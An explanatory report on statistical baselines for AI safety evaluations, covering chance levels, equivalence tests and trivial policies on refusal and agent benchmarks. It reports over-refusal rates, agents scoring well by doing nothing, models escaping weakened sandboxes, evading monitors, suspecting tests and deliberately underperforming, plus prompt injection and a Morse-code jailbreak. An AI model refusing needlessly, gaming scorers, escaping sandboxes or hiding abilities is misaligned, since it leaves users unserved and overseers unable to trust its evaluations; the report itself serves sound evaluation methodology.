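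The stronger baseline changes few conclusions when researchers try few prompts and the models perform well. When Yauney and Mimno applied it to published results from 11 models with ten prompts per task, all but 5 of the 152 scores above chance also exceeded it.

They also checked whether beating the maximum random baseline predicts above-chance performance on new items. They chose the best prompt on three quarters of each task and tested it on the rest. When the prompt's first score beat the ordinary chance level, it scored above chance on the new items 81% of the time. When its first score beat the maximum random baseline, this rose to 92%. However, 21% of the prompts that beat chance on new items had first scores that didn't beat the maximum random baseline, compared with 2% for the ordinary chance level.

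The method treats the t tries as independent, but two similar prompts usually produce many of the same answers, so 200 prompts may offer fewer chances to get lucky than 200 guessers would. The baseline is then too strict. Evaluators who have new items can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting its score on another, where the ordinary chance level applies. Otherwise, readers need to know the number of tries. Yauney and Mimno checked 20 conference papers from 2023 and found three that explicitly reported the best of several prompts. Only one of the three gave the number of times it had used the test items.

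### Evidence that an ability is absent

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety research often has to show that a model can't do something, whereas most AI research tries to show that it can. A score that is not significantly different from chance isn't enough to show inability, because a test with too few questions can produce the same result even when the model has some ability.

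Suppose a model gets 27 of 100 four-option items right. This is well below the threshold of 33, so it doesn't show that the model knows any of the answers. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 19% to 36%. By the formula for chance-adjusted accuracy, a true rate of 36% would mean the model knows about 15% of the answers, which could matter a great deal if the items are about how to grow a dangerous virus.

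A short test can easily miss a small amount of knowledge. On four-option questions, a model that knows 10% of the answers and guesses the rest has an expected score of 32.5%. On 100 items, it would miss the threshold of 33 correct answers about half the time, but on 1,000 items it would almost always reach the threshold of 274.

A very strict standard can hide an ability too. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) asks models to find the first step of a path through a branching network without writing out their reasoning. It counts a model as better than guessing only if a guesser would do as well less than once in 100,000 attempts. At a depth of six steps, GPT-5.4 did not meet that standard. In the ten-branch version, its skill score was 0.17, or about 25 right out of 100. A guesser would average 10 and reach 25 only about once in 76,000 attempts. GPT-5.4's average skill score across the five versions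 at that depth was 0.19. It rose to 0.63 when the prompt included three solved examples, so the model could evidently do more than the first result had established.

**Equivalence testing** asks whether an effect is too small to matter. No statistical procedure can confirm that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, but researchers can reject effects above a chosen size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a procedure with two one-sided tests:

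1. Before collecting data, choose the smallest positive and negative effects that would matter.
2. Test whether the data reject an effect at least as large as the positive limit.
3. Test whether they reject an effect at least as far below zero as the negative limit.

If the data reject both, any remaining effect is probably too small to matter. For a dangerous ability, only the upper limit is a concern, so one test is enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends a related method for claims that a new system is at least as safe as another. The evaluator states a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse the new system could be without the difference mattering.

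As an example, suppose evaluators decide that knowing less than 10% of the answers on a four-option test would be harmless. They must then reject a true success rate of 32.5% or more:

| | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Score that shows better than guessing | 33 or more | 274 or more |
| Score that shows less than 10% knowledge | 24 or fewer | 300 or fewer |
| Chance that a pure guesser passes the second test | 46% | Over 99.9% |

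The model with 27 right out of 100 passes neither test, so the result is inconclusive. With only 100 items, even a model that guesses at random would fail more than half the time to show that any advantage over chance is smaller than the evaluators care about. With 1,000 items, a score between 274 and 300 passes both tests, so the model does better than guessing, but by too little to matter to them.

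The same reading applies to some of the unlearning results described earlier. After Li and colleagues applied their method CUT, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on dangerous biology and Yi-34B scored 30.9%. On 1,273 items, the number in O'Brien and colleagues' later study, both scores would be significantly above 25%. Only Zephyr-7B's score would also be low enough to reject the hypothesis that the model knows 10% of the answers, which requires at most 385 right answers, or 30.2%. The 10% margin is only an example. Evaluators should choose their margin before they see the scores, since almost any result can pass if the margin is wide enough.

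The same reasoning applies when a test finds no failures. If none of 100 prompts produces a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies to prompts of that kind could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out that laboratories can calculate before a test how large it must be to support a given claim.

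Adding more test items will not reveal an ability that appears only with a kind of prompt nobody tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently provided bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. An equivalence test can at most show that the ability is negligible on the kind of item tested, with the prompts and tools that the evaluators used.

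### Scores below chance

The binomial test can also detect scores below chance. On 100 four-option items, a guesser gets 17 or fewer right only 3.8% of the time. A score that low suggests that something is making correct answers less likely than they would be under guessing.

The simplest explanation for a score below chance is a reversed label. If someone swaps "safe" and "unsafe" in the answer key, a detector that is right 80% of the time will score 20%. A flawed test can have a similar effect, for example if models avoid an option because of its wording. Mathstral, another model that Gabay and colleagues tested, scored 21.9%, compared with 28% for guessing. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key exactly, so replies in the wrong format may account for part of the gap.

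A below-chance score is evidence of hidden knowledge only if the model has to choose from the listed options. For example, a model that had to choose between two branches could get every item wrong only by telling them apart. In *The Depth Ceiling*, one small model got every item wrong in a version with two branches, but it could name any point in the network and most likely often named points on neither branch.

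Below-chance performance is also hard to detect on short tests with many options. Someone guessing at random on 20 ten-option items gets every item wrong 12% of the time, so even a score of zero is weak evidence of below-chance performance. With two options per item, a random guesser gets all 20 wrong only about once in a million attempts.

Clinical psychologists use two-option tests of this kind to detect feigned impairment. A person who claims to have lost a memory or a sense repeatedly chooses between a right and a wrong answer. Someone with a genuine impairment should score about 50%, while someone who knows the right answers and deliberately avoids them will score lower. In Tsuji (2023), *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, a theft suspect who claimed an intellectual disability had to say which of two sets of coins was worth more. He chose the wrong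 set more than ten times in a row. The probability of ten wrong guesses in a row is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

*Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier case in which a patient had to remember a five-digit number and pick it from two options. He chose after a delay of 5, 10 or 15 seconds, with 24 trials at each delay. A five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after 5 seconds and below chance after the longer delays, perhaps because he expected a real memory problem to get worse with time.

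Such tests rarely misclassify people with genuine impairments, but they miss many who are pretending. In the laboratory studies that Orthey and colleagues cite, the tests correctly classified about 95% of genuine performers but only 40% to 60% of feigners. Almost half of the feigners mixed right and wrong answers to score near 50%. A chance-level score therefore doesn't prove that an impairment is real.

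The order of right and wrong answers can sometimes reveal that someone is only pretending to guess. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and analysed those who had tried to look random. On the standard version of the test, their total scores were indistinguishable from those of simulated guessers. But people who try to look random switch between right and wrong answers too often, about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Counting the switches separated the students from the simulated guessers moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.69.

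Another approach is to replace chance with a more suitable baseline. In the Test of Memory Malingering, people see 50 drawings and then try to pick each one out of a pair. A score of 18 or lower would be significantly below chance. But the task is easier than it looks, and people with real impairments can usually do it. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* therefore gives 45 or lower on the later trials as grounds for suspecting malingering, so a score of 40 is suspicious even though it is far above chance.

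A below-chance score could indicate that a language model is deliberately underperforming, but a model that scores at or above chance may still be doing so, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) found with three small models.

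## Pass rates and trivial policies

A refusal test or an agent task has no list of options, so it has no 1/k chance baseline. The matching baseline is a trivial policy, a fixed behaviour that ignores the request. Four policies cover most tests: refuse everything, comply with everything, do nothing, and act at random. The evaluator runs the policy on the same items and with the same scorer as the models. A short script is usually enough, since it only has to return "I cannot help" or an empty reply.

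On a test made up only of harmful requests, refusing everything scores 100%, complying with everything scores 0%, and refusing a random 30% of requests scores about 30%. The skill score is undefined for such a test because its formula divides by the gap between a perfect score and the best trivial policy's score, which is zero here. The test can detect a model that complies too often, but a high score isn't evidence that the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

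### Refusing everything on TRIDENT-Bench

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRIDENT-Bench, a set of 2,635 requests that would breach professional codes in finance, law or medicine, such as a lawyer asking how to leak client information to the press. Two language models rate each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Hui and colleagues point out that a model could get the best possible score by declining every request, even if it understood nothing about professional ethics.

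They therefore also gave the models 2,000 harmless questions in each field, taken from existing benchmarks, and counted how many each model declined. These are some of the results:

| Model | Law | Finance | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1.10% | 0.83% | 1.01% |
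| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.99% | 0.72% | 1.10% |

The other models also declined less than 1%, so none of the 19 models tested came close to refusing everything.

But this check rules out little else, because the two sets of prompts look so different. The harmless ones are exam-style questions, while the harmful ones read like messages to a lawyer, doctor or financial adviser. A model that answered exam questions and refused every request for professional advice would score perfectly on both sets but be useless to a professional.

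A harder check would use harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. The benchmark's annotator instructions already contain a few. For example, they contrast a request to secretly look up a patient's chart with "What are HIPAA-compliant ways to access medical records?" (HIPAA is the US health-privacy law.) A model that refused both would be over-refusing in a way the exam questions can't detect.

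A trivial policy can also achieve a perfect false-rejection rate, since a model that complies with every request never rejects a harmless question. Hui and colleagues found that Saul-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in law, declined 0.0% of the harmless legal questions but frequently complied with unethical ones.

### Pairing harmful and harmless requests

XSTest pairs overtly harmful prompts with harmless ones that superficially resemble them. A question about how to kill a computer process would be a typical harmless prompt. Wang and colleagues ran XSTest on models released in 2024 and 2025. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts, so they all look fairly safe on that half of the test. But Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, while no other model refused more than 15%.

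A single index can combine the two halves:

index = safe rate + helpful rate − 1

The safe rate is the share of harmful requests that get a safe response, and the helpful rate is the share of harmless requests that get a helpful one.

| Policy or model | Safe rate | Helpful rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Comply with everything | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Refuse a random 30% | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
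| A cautious model | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

If the cautious model's developer reported only the 99%, readers would not learn that the model refuses two in five harmless requests. On XSTest, Claude 3 Haiku's index can't exceed 1.00 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.40, even if it refused every harmful prompt. Every other model except o3-mini has an index of at least 0.83 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.68. In the coding test described earlier, Claude Haiku 5.5 has an index of 0.843 + 0.989 − 1 = 0.83.

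The index is the Peirce score with harmful requests in place of tornadoes and refusals in place of warnings. The safe rate is the hit rate, and 1 minus the helpful rate is the false-alarm rate. Every policy that ignores the request has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so it scores zero.

It also hides which kind of error a model makes. A permissive model with a safe rate of 0.60 and a helpful rate of 0.99 has the same index as the cautious one, 0.59. Suppose each model receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful:

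| | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it complies with | 1 | 40 |
| Harmless requests it refuses | 39,960 | 999 |

The cautious model gives 39 fewer harmful replies but 38,961 more needless refusals, or 999 for each harmful reply avoided. The two models are equally good only if one harmful reply does as much damage as 999 needless refusals. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, the index ranks models correctly when a harmful reply is (1 − p)/p times as bad as a needless refusal.

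That ratio depends on the traffic, not the harm. A weight of 999 is far too high for a rude limerick and probably far too low for help with a biological weapon. Developers should therefore publish both rates alongside the index so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Agents that do nothing

In tests of agents, the first trivial policy to check is doing nothing. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a widely used test in which an agent handles customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent talks with a customer played by a language model, looks up and changes records in a database, and must follow written rules. The scorer checks whether the database ends up in the correct state and, on some tasks, whether the agent gave the customer the required information.

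Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should decline and leave the database unchanged. But an agent that sends empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes these tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks.

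The original τ-bench paper reports that GPT-4o passes about 35% of airline tasks and 61% of retail tasks. Measured against an agent that does nothing, its skill scores are −0.05 and 0.59, which means it does slightly worse than doing nothing on airline tasks and much better on retail tasks.

Several later models also scored below the do-nothing agent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports results for 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven of them scored below 38%. The skill scores here are calculated from the pass rates:

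| Agent | Pass rate | Skill against doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44% | 0.10 |
| Do nothing | 38% | 0 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30% | −0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | −0.35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10% | −0.45 |

GPT-5 could still be more useful to an airline than the do-nothing agent despite its negative skill score, because the score depends only on how many tasks it passed, not which ones. If all 15 of its passes were among the 31 tasks that the do-nothing agent fails, GPT-5 would be quite capable. If they were all among the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes, it would be almost useless. Its pass rate would be 30% in both cases. Evaluators can tell the cases apart by reporting separate pass rates for tasks that require a change to the database and tasks that don't, much as recall and specificity separate the two kinds of error in a detector.

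Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that always recites the whole database. On 2% of airline tasks, the scorer checks whether the agent's reply contains a piece of text from the database, so this agent passes those as well. That brings the total for airline tasks to 40%.

Acting at random would probably score much worse than doing nothing. Random changes would rarely produce the exact database state required to pass, and they would also fail the tasks that require no change. When there are several trivial policies, the relevant baseline is the one with the highest score.

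Stricter scoring can favour the do-nothing agent further. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a measure that counts a task only if the agent passes it in all five attempts. Their 13 models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 20.8% on the airline tasks. The do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it would still score 38%.

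Errors in the benchmark caused part of the models' shortfall. Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks, including reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer, and database errors. Without those tasks, the models' average rose to 40.0%. That figure can't be compared with the old baseline of 38%, because removing tasks changes the baseline too. The do-nothing agent would have to be run again on the remaining 25 tasks, where it could score anywhere from 0% to 76%, depending on how many of its 19 passes are among them.

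### Whether the benchmark has been repaired

The successor, τ²-bench, still has the problem. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, mention τ-bench among the benchmarks that developers repaired after outside audits. But their own audit of τ²-bench, published in November 2026, found 24 airline tasks whose reference solution leaves the database unchanged. One of these also requires the agent to give the customer certain information. The other 23 have no further check, so an agent that does nothing gets full marks.

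The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks, according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026). The do-nothing agent therefore passes 46% of them, more than the 38% that Zhu and colleagues found in the original τ-bench.

That paper also shows that the pass rate doesn't reveal how often an agent makes wrongful changes to the database. In 100 attempts at the airline tasks, an agent based on Qwen3-235B passed 39% and made wrongful changes, such as extra ones that the task didn't call for, in 54. The do-nothing agent would have scored seven points higher without making any wrongful changes. The paper warns against comparing its results with published scores because it used a different model to play the customer, but the do-nothing agent never replies, so its score doesn't depend on which model plays the customer.

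Other benchmarks reuse the scoring rule. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes an airline test with 50 cases converted from τ²-bench, and keeps the same reward so that results are comparable. It records whether the agent followed the airline's policy but does not count this in the score. If the cases are the same 50 tasks, the baseline is also 46%.

This would not be difficult to fix in principle. The scorer could require the agent to tell the customer that the change isn't possible, as it already requires specific information on other tasks. Until then, evaluators can leave out the affected tasks, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments, or report the do-nothing score beside the models' scores.

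Doing nothing is a much weaker policy on many other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work at a command line, and on 39 scientific tasks from TB-Science, and it failed all 72. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix faults in software, an empty patch failed consistently on 138 of the 140 tasks they tested.

A scorer that fails the do-nothing agent can still be too lenient, because the do-nothing baseline doesn't measure how much credit the scorer gives for work that is nearly right. On 33 other τ²-bench tasks, the scorer rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution that skipped a required step. It rejected an average of only 53% of the near misses per task.

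### When failure looks like safety

An agent that does nothing gets credit on some τ-bench tasks, and on every task in a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, such as AgentHarm. AgentHarm's scorer calculates the share of steps the agent completed in each harmful task, and Wang and colleagues subtract the average from 1 to get a safety score. The scorer also records refusals, but the safety score doesn't use them. A harmful step left undone therefore counts as safe, whether the agent refused, misunderstood the task or called the wrong tool.

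Llama-3.1-8B has the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compare, but it is also one of the weakest. It scores 30.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, while o3-mini scores 77.2% and has an AgentHarm safety score of 0.77. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B called nearly every R-Judge record unsafe. A small model that struggles with tools could get 0.89 on AgentHarm without refusing many requests.

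InjecAgent, another test in the same audit, gives some reason to suspect this. It measures whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in the output of a tool. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on only 116 of 300 items, so its score depends on how the evaluator counts the other 184:

| Model | Valid outputs | Invalid ones left out | Invalid ones count as successful attacks | Invalid ones count as safe |
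|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 116 of 300 | 31.9% | 12.3% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 297 of 300 | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.3% |
| o3-mini | 300 of 300 | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |

If invalid outputs count as safe, a program that produces only invalid outputs would score 100%. Under the same rule, Llama-3.1-8B appears slightly more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The AgentHarm scores partly reflect refusals. Wang and colleagues used a second model to count refusals in the transcripts and found that the refusal rate correlated with the safety score at 0.69 across 19 models. Individual models could still score well by failing at the tasks, and the correlation doesn't show whether Llama-3.1-8B is one of them.

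If a model is safe only because it can't operate the tools, that safety could disappear with better tools or a more capable successor. A model that recognises and refuses harmful tasks should keep refusing when its tools improve, although a jailbreak might still get around its refusals.

The most useful control is a harmless version of each task, with the same tools and number of steps but an acceptable goal. Here are three invented agents, each with a safety score of 0.89:

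| | Selective refuser | Incapable agent | Indiscriminate refuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 88% | 0% | 88% |
| Harmful steps completed | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Harmless steps completed | 90% | 11% | 11% |

The selective refuser completes 90% of the harmless steps, so its low score on the harmful ones must come from declining them. The incapable agent and the indiscriminate refuser each do as badly on the harmless steps as on the harmful ones, and only the refusal counts distinguish them. An evaluation therefore needs both the harmless tasks and the refusal counts.

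The comparison works only if the two versions are equally difficult. If the harmless tasks are easier, a merely incompetent agent will look as if it is holding back on the harmful ones. AgentDojo, the fourth test in the audit, avoids some of this problem by measuring both whether an attack on the agent succeeds and whether the agent completes the user's task in the same environment. An agent that does nothing there resists every attack but completes no tasks.

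Kirgis and colleagues describe "soft refusals", in which a model stops engaging with a task without saying why. These look the same as failures in the final score, which makes refusals hard to count. Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs of what an agent did as well as its score. For a test like AgentHarm, even a modest sample of transcripts could show whether a model was declining tasks or failing at them.

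### The objection that nobody ships such a model

Scoring a trivial policy, such as a model that refuses everything or an airline agent that never answers, is a way to test the measure, even if no company would release one. If refusing everything gets the top score, a real model can improve its score by refusing more, even if it gets no better at recognising harm. Claude 3 Haiku, a released product, refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

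The risk is greater when developers train on the score. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system that improves itself using a flawed check will get better at exploiting the flaw. An agent trained on the τ²-bench airline score could raise its score by doing nothing whenever a request looked difficult, since doing nothing is correct on almost half of the tasks.

The objection has some merit where a developer already reports both rates. Anyone can work out that refusing everything scores 100% on one and 0% on the other, so running that policy adds no information.

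Agent tasks are different because the result depends on scorer details that are easy to overlook. In one TB-Science task, an agent must write a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The task comes with a placeholder program that always returns the centre of the plate, and the official tests include a check that rejects it. When Zhang and colleagues had a general-purpose coding agent write its own tests for the same task, the placeholder passed them.

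## What developers' reports state and omit

Developers could report the score of an agent that does nothing or a model that refuses everything as a baseline beside most of their safety results, since it takes little work to produce. At least one developer reports a baseline. In other cases, the report contains enough detail for a reader to calculate it.

### Figures from recent reports

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with stronger safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Fable. The table includes three results for these models, taken from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The results for other models come from earlier sections. The rows illustrate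 different kinds of test and are not a representative sample.

| Result | Reported figure | Size of test | Procedure without the ability | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP chemistry, models in Reflection AI's report | 58.6% to 78.2% correct | 408 questions | Guess uniformly | 25% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6, biological-risk knowledge | 78.3% correct, or 85.0% if refusals count as correct | 32 tries per question | Refuse everything | 0%, or 100% if refusals count as correct |
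| Claude Haiku 5.5, prohibited coding requests | 84.3% refused | 61 requests, ten runs each | Refuse everything | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, permitted coding requests | 98.9% helped | 61 requests, ten runs each | Refuse everything | 0% |
| Mythos 5.2, leaving a sandbox | 3.1% of scenarios | More than 1,800 scenarios | Do nothing | 0% |
| Mythos 5.2, finding known vulnerabilities | 89.6% found | 1,829 vulnerabilities | Report nothing | 0% |
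| Fable 5.2, requests blocked by safeguards | About 55% fewer than Fable 5.1 | Early use of three products | Block nothing | 100% fewer |

Reflection AI published the 25% baseline, and the others follow from the scoring rules. The trivial procedure does better than the model in four of the seven rows: the biology test when refusals count as correct, the prohibited coding requests, the sandbox test and the blocked requests. This doesn't mean the models did badly, but each of those four figures needs a second one beside it. Anthropic supplies one for the coding requests in the next row.

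In the sandbox test, Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's isolated environment and recorded how often the model used credentials or files placed outside it. Models could solve most scenarios only by escaping. An agent that gave up immediately would therefore have a perfect escape rate of zero, and a low rate could reflect either restraint or lack of skill.

Help Net Security reports escape rates of 39% for Mythos 5, 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering, so a lack of skill is unlikely to explain why it escaped less often than Mythos 5.1. If the scenarios are independent, the margin of error on Mythos 5.2's 3.1% rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference from Opus 5.5 but not the difference from Mythos 5.1.

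The low rate may also be due to the models' suspicion that they were being tested, which Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this suspicion makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Comparing the rate with a do-nothing baseline or an earlier model's score cannot correct for it.

The figure for blocked requests gives a relative change but not the block rate. A 55% fall could mean that the safeguards used to block 20% of requests and now block 9%, or that they used to block 0.2% and now block 0.09%. Help Net Security also reports falls of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. If those two categories cover all the blocks, roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. But relative changes alone aren't enough to calculate how often the safeguards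 block a request.

Switching the safeguards off would reduce blocks by 100%, so fewer blocks are an improvement only if the safeguards still stop dangerous requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those in Fable 5.1. Readers could judge that claim if they knew the share of dangerous requests each version blocks.

The vulnerability test measures recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that a model finds. Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Mythos 5.2 scored 8.3 percentage points higher, which is equivalent to finding 10% more vulnerabilities or missing 44% fewer. With 1,829 vulnerabilities in the test, that lead is far too large to be luck. But recall doesn't measure how many false reports a developer would have to read. A tool that flagged every function in a program would find nearly all the known vulnerabilities, unless the scoring penalised or limited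 false reports.

A skill score also depends on the highest score a model could get. In ExploitGym, another cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 succeeded on 341 of 869 tasks, or 39%. thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that not all of the tasks are solvable. If only 600 were, the model would have solved 57% of them, and a reader who took 869 as the perfect score would underestimate how close it came to the highest possible score.

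According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 94% on asking for confirmation before consequential actions in general, and almost 100% for financial transactions and high-stakes messages. If the test counts only the occasions when the agent should have asked, an agent that asked before every action would score 100%, even though it would often interrupt the user unnecessarily. Readers therefore also need to know how often the agent asks when it doesn't need to.

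### Results described in words

Many readers will see only the executive summary of a system card, where the developer often describes results without giving the rates. In the summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests" and that its rate of harmless responses to single messages was slightly lower than Opus 5's, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. The summary covers both kinds of error, which is better than giving a refusal rate alone, but readers can't calculate an index from "rarely" and "slightly lower".

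The same summary mentions uncertainty at least once, noting that the election-integrity results were slightly below those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. This helps readers avoid overinterpreting a small drop, but it concerns only the difference between the two models. Both could be close to a trivial policy or far above one.

Sometimes the wording leaves open whether a model has improved at all. In the summary of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more often. Refusing additional requests at random would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses 60% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones, and then starts refusing 30% of everything it would otherwise have accepted:

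| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests refused | 60% | 72% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 33.5% |
| Safe rate + helpful rate − 1 | 0.55 | 0.385 |

The new model refuses more malicious requests but is worse at telling them apart from benign ones. Anthropic's phrase "much more reliably" suggests that Sonnet 5 did better than this, but only the refusal rates on both kinds of request, for Sonnet 5 and the model it is compared with, could confirm it.

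Anthropic tested how Opus 5.5 behaves as an agent without the additional safeguards used in production. Users of the finished product may therefore see fewer harmful actions than in the test, and possibly more refusals. A trivial policy run on the same test would be a baseline only for the model without those safeguards.

### Graders and monitors

When a model grades the responses, its error rate limits how low the reported figures can go. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations resembling real use and found that it pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers more often than its predecessor. According to thezvi, OpenAI thinks the rise could come from a difference in false positives between the two models and plans to investigate.

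A small change in false positives can have a large effect when the behaviour is rare. Suppose both models misbehave in 0.1% of conversations and the grader catches every case:

| | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of misbehaviour | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Good conversations wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Reported rate of misbehaviour | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The reported rate nearly doubles although the behaviour hasn't changed. A model that never misbehaved would still have a reported rate of 0.5% or 1.0%, which is the baseline here. A developer can estimate this baseline by having people check a sample of the flagged conversations. thezvi argues that readers should assume the worst case until OpenAI has done such an investigation.

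False positives can also make a model seem to get worse on a harmlessness test. thezvi noticed that some of Fable 5.2's harmlessness results had worsened, and suspects that the model was often right and the scoring rubric wrong. Comparing the grader with human experts could test this guess.

Systems that monitor AI agents are also detectors. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* mentions that OpenAI published work in October 2026 on testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to evade or disable the monitors. Tests on incidents measure recall. Evaluators also need many ordinary sessions to estimate how many alarms would be false, because ordinary sessions greatly outnumber incidents in practice.

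An alignment assessment, which checks whether a model has aims its developer didn't intend, can also be treated as a detector. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that a clean result counts as evidence of safety only if the assessment has high recall, meaning that it would usually find a problem if there were one. In this reasoning, a clean result lowers the earlier estimate of how likely misalignment is, by an amount that depends on the assessment's recall.

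For example, suppose the initial probability of misalignment is 10% and an aligned model always gets a clean result:

| Recall of the assessment | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row is the silent detector again, so a clean result leaves the estimate unchanged. But nobody knows the recall of a real assessment very precisely. Redwood Research adds that recall is high only if the model can't evade detection and training hasn't hidden misaligned behaviour without removing it. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion during testing, which is a reason to doubt that they couldn't evade detection.

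### Anthropic's recommendations

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published advice on building better safety evaluations. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic recommends measuring how willing a model is to comply with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones.

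Anthropic also criticises the use of refusal rates for conversations about suicide and self-harm. A model that refuses every such question could do well on a refusal test while giving no support and directing no one to human help. Anthropic calls such refusals "a failure" in themselves. If evaluators score support instead of refusals, the score of a model that refuses everything drops from 100% to about 0%.

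The new rule would need its own check against a trivial policy, though. An obvious one to run is replying to every message with the number of a crisis line, which might pass many of the items. For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic recommends that models engage with legitimate requests but leave out operational details that could help someone cause harm. The trivial policy in those areas might be to reply with a paragraph of general background that never answers the question.

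Another recommendation is to test longer conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. A model can score high on single messages but much lower on whole conversations. If it responds safely to 98% of messages and its errors are independent, it responds safely to all five messages in a conversation only about 90% of the time. Gradual escalation would probably make later messages harder than the first, so the figure could be lower. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in multi-turn conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations.

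Ryan also reports Anthropic's observation that seemingly minor choices can change results, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the options are arranged. Anthropic wants developers to document their test configurations so that others can reproduce the results. This would also help readers calculate the chance level from the number of options and the marking rule, and the majority-class baseline from the class shares. Shortcut baselines and agent policies are harder because running them requires access to the items or the scorer.

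Full access to test items won't always be possible. Publishing the items of a test on biological weapons could spread dangerous information and let developers train on the answers. When the items are withheld, only the developer can run the baseline, which makes it more important to publish the result.

Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. Both are useful, but neither replaces a baseline. The silent detector is worthless, yet its accuracy on the 1,000 transcripts is 95%, with a narrow and correctly calculated 95% confidence interval of about 93.6% to 96.4%.

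### Whether the results support the conclusions

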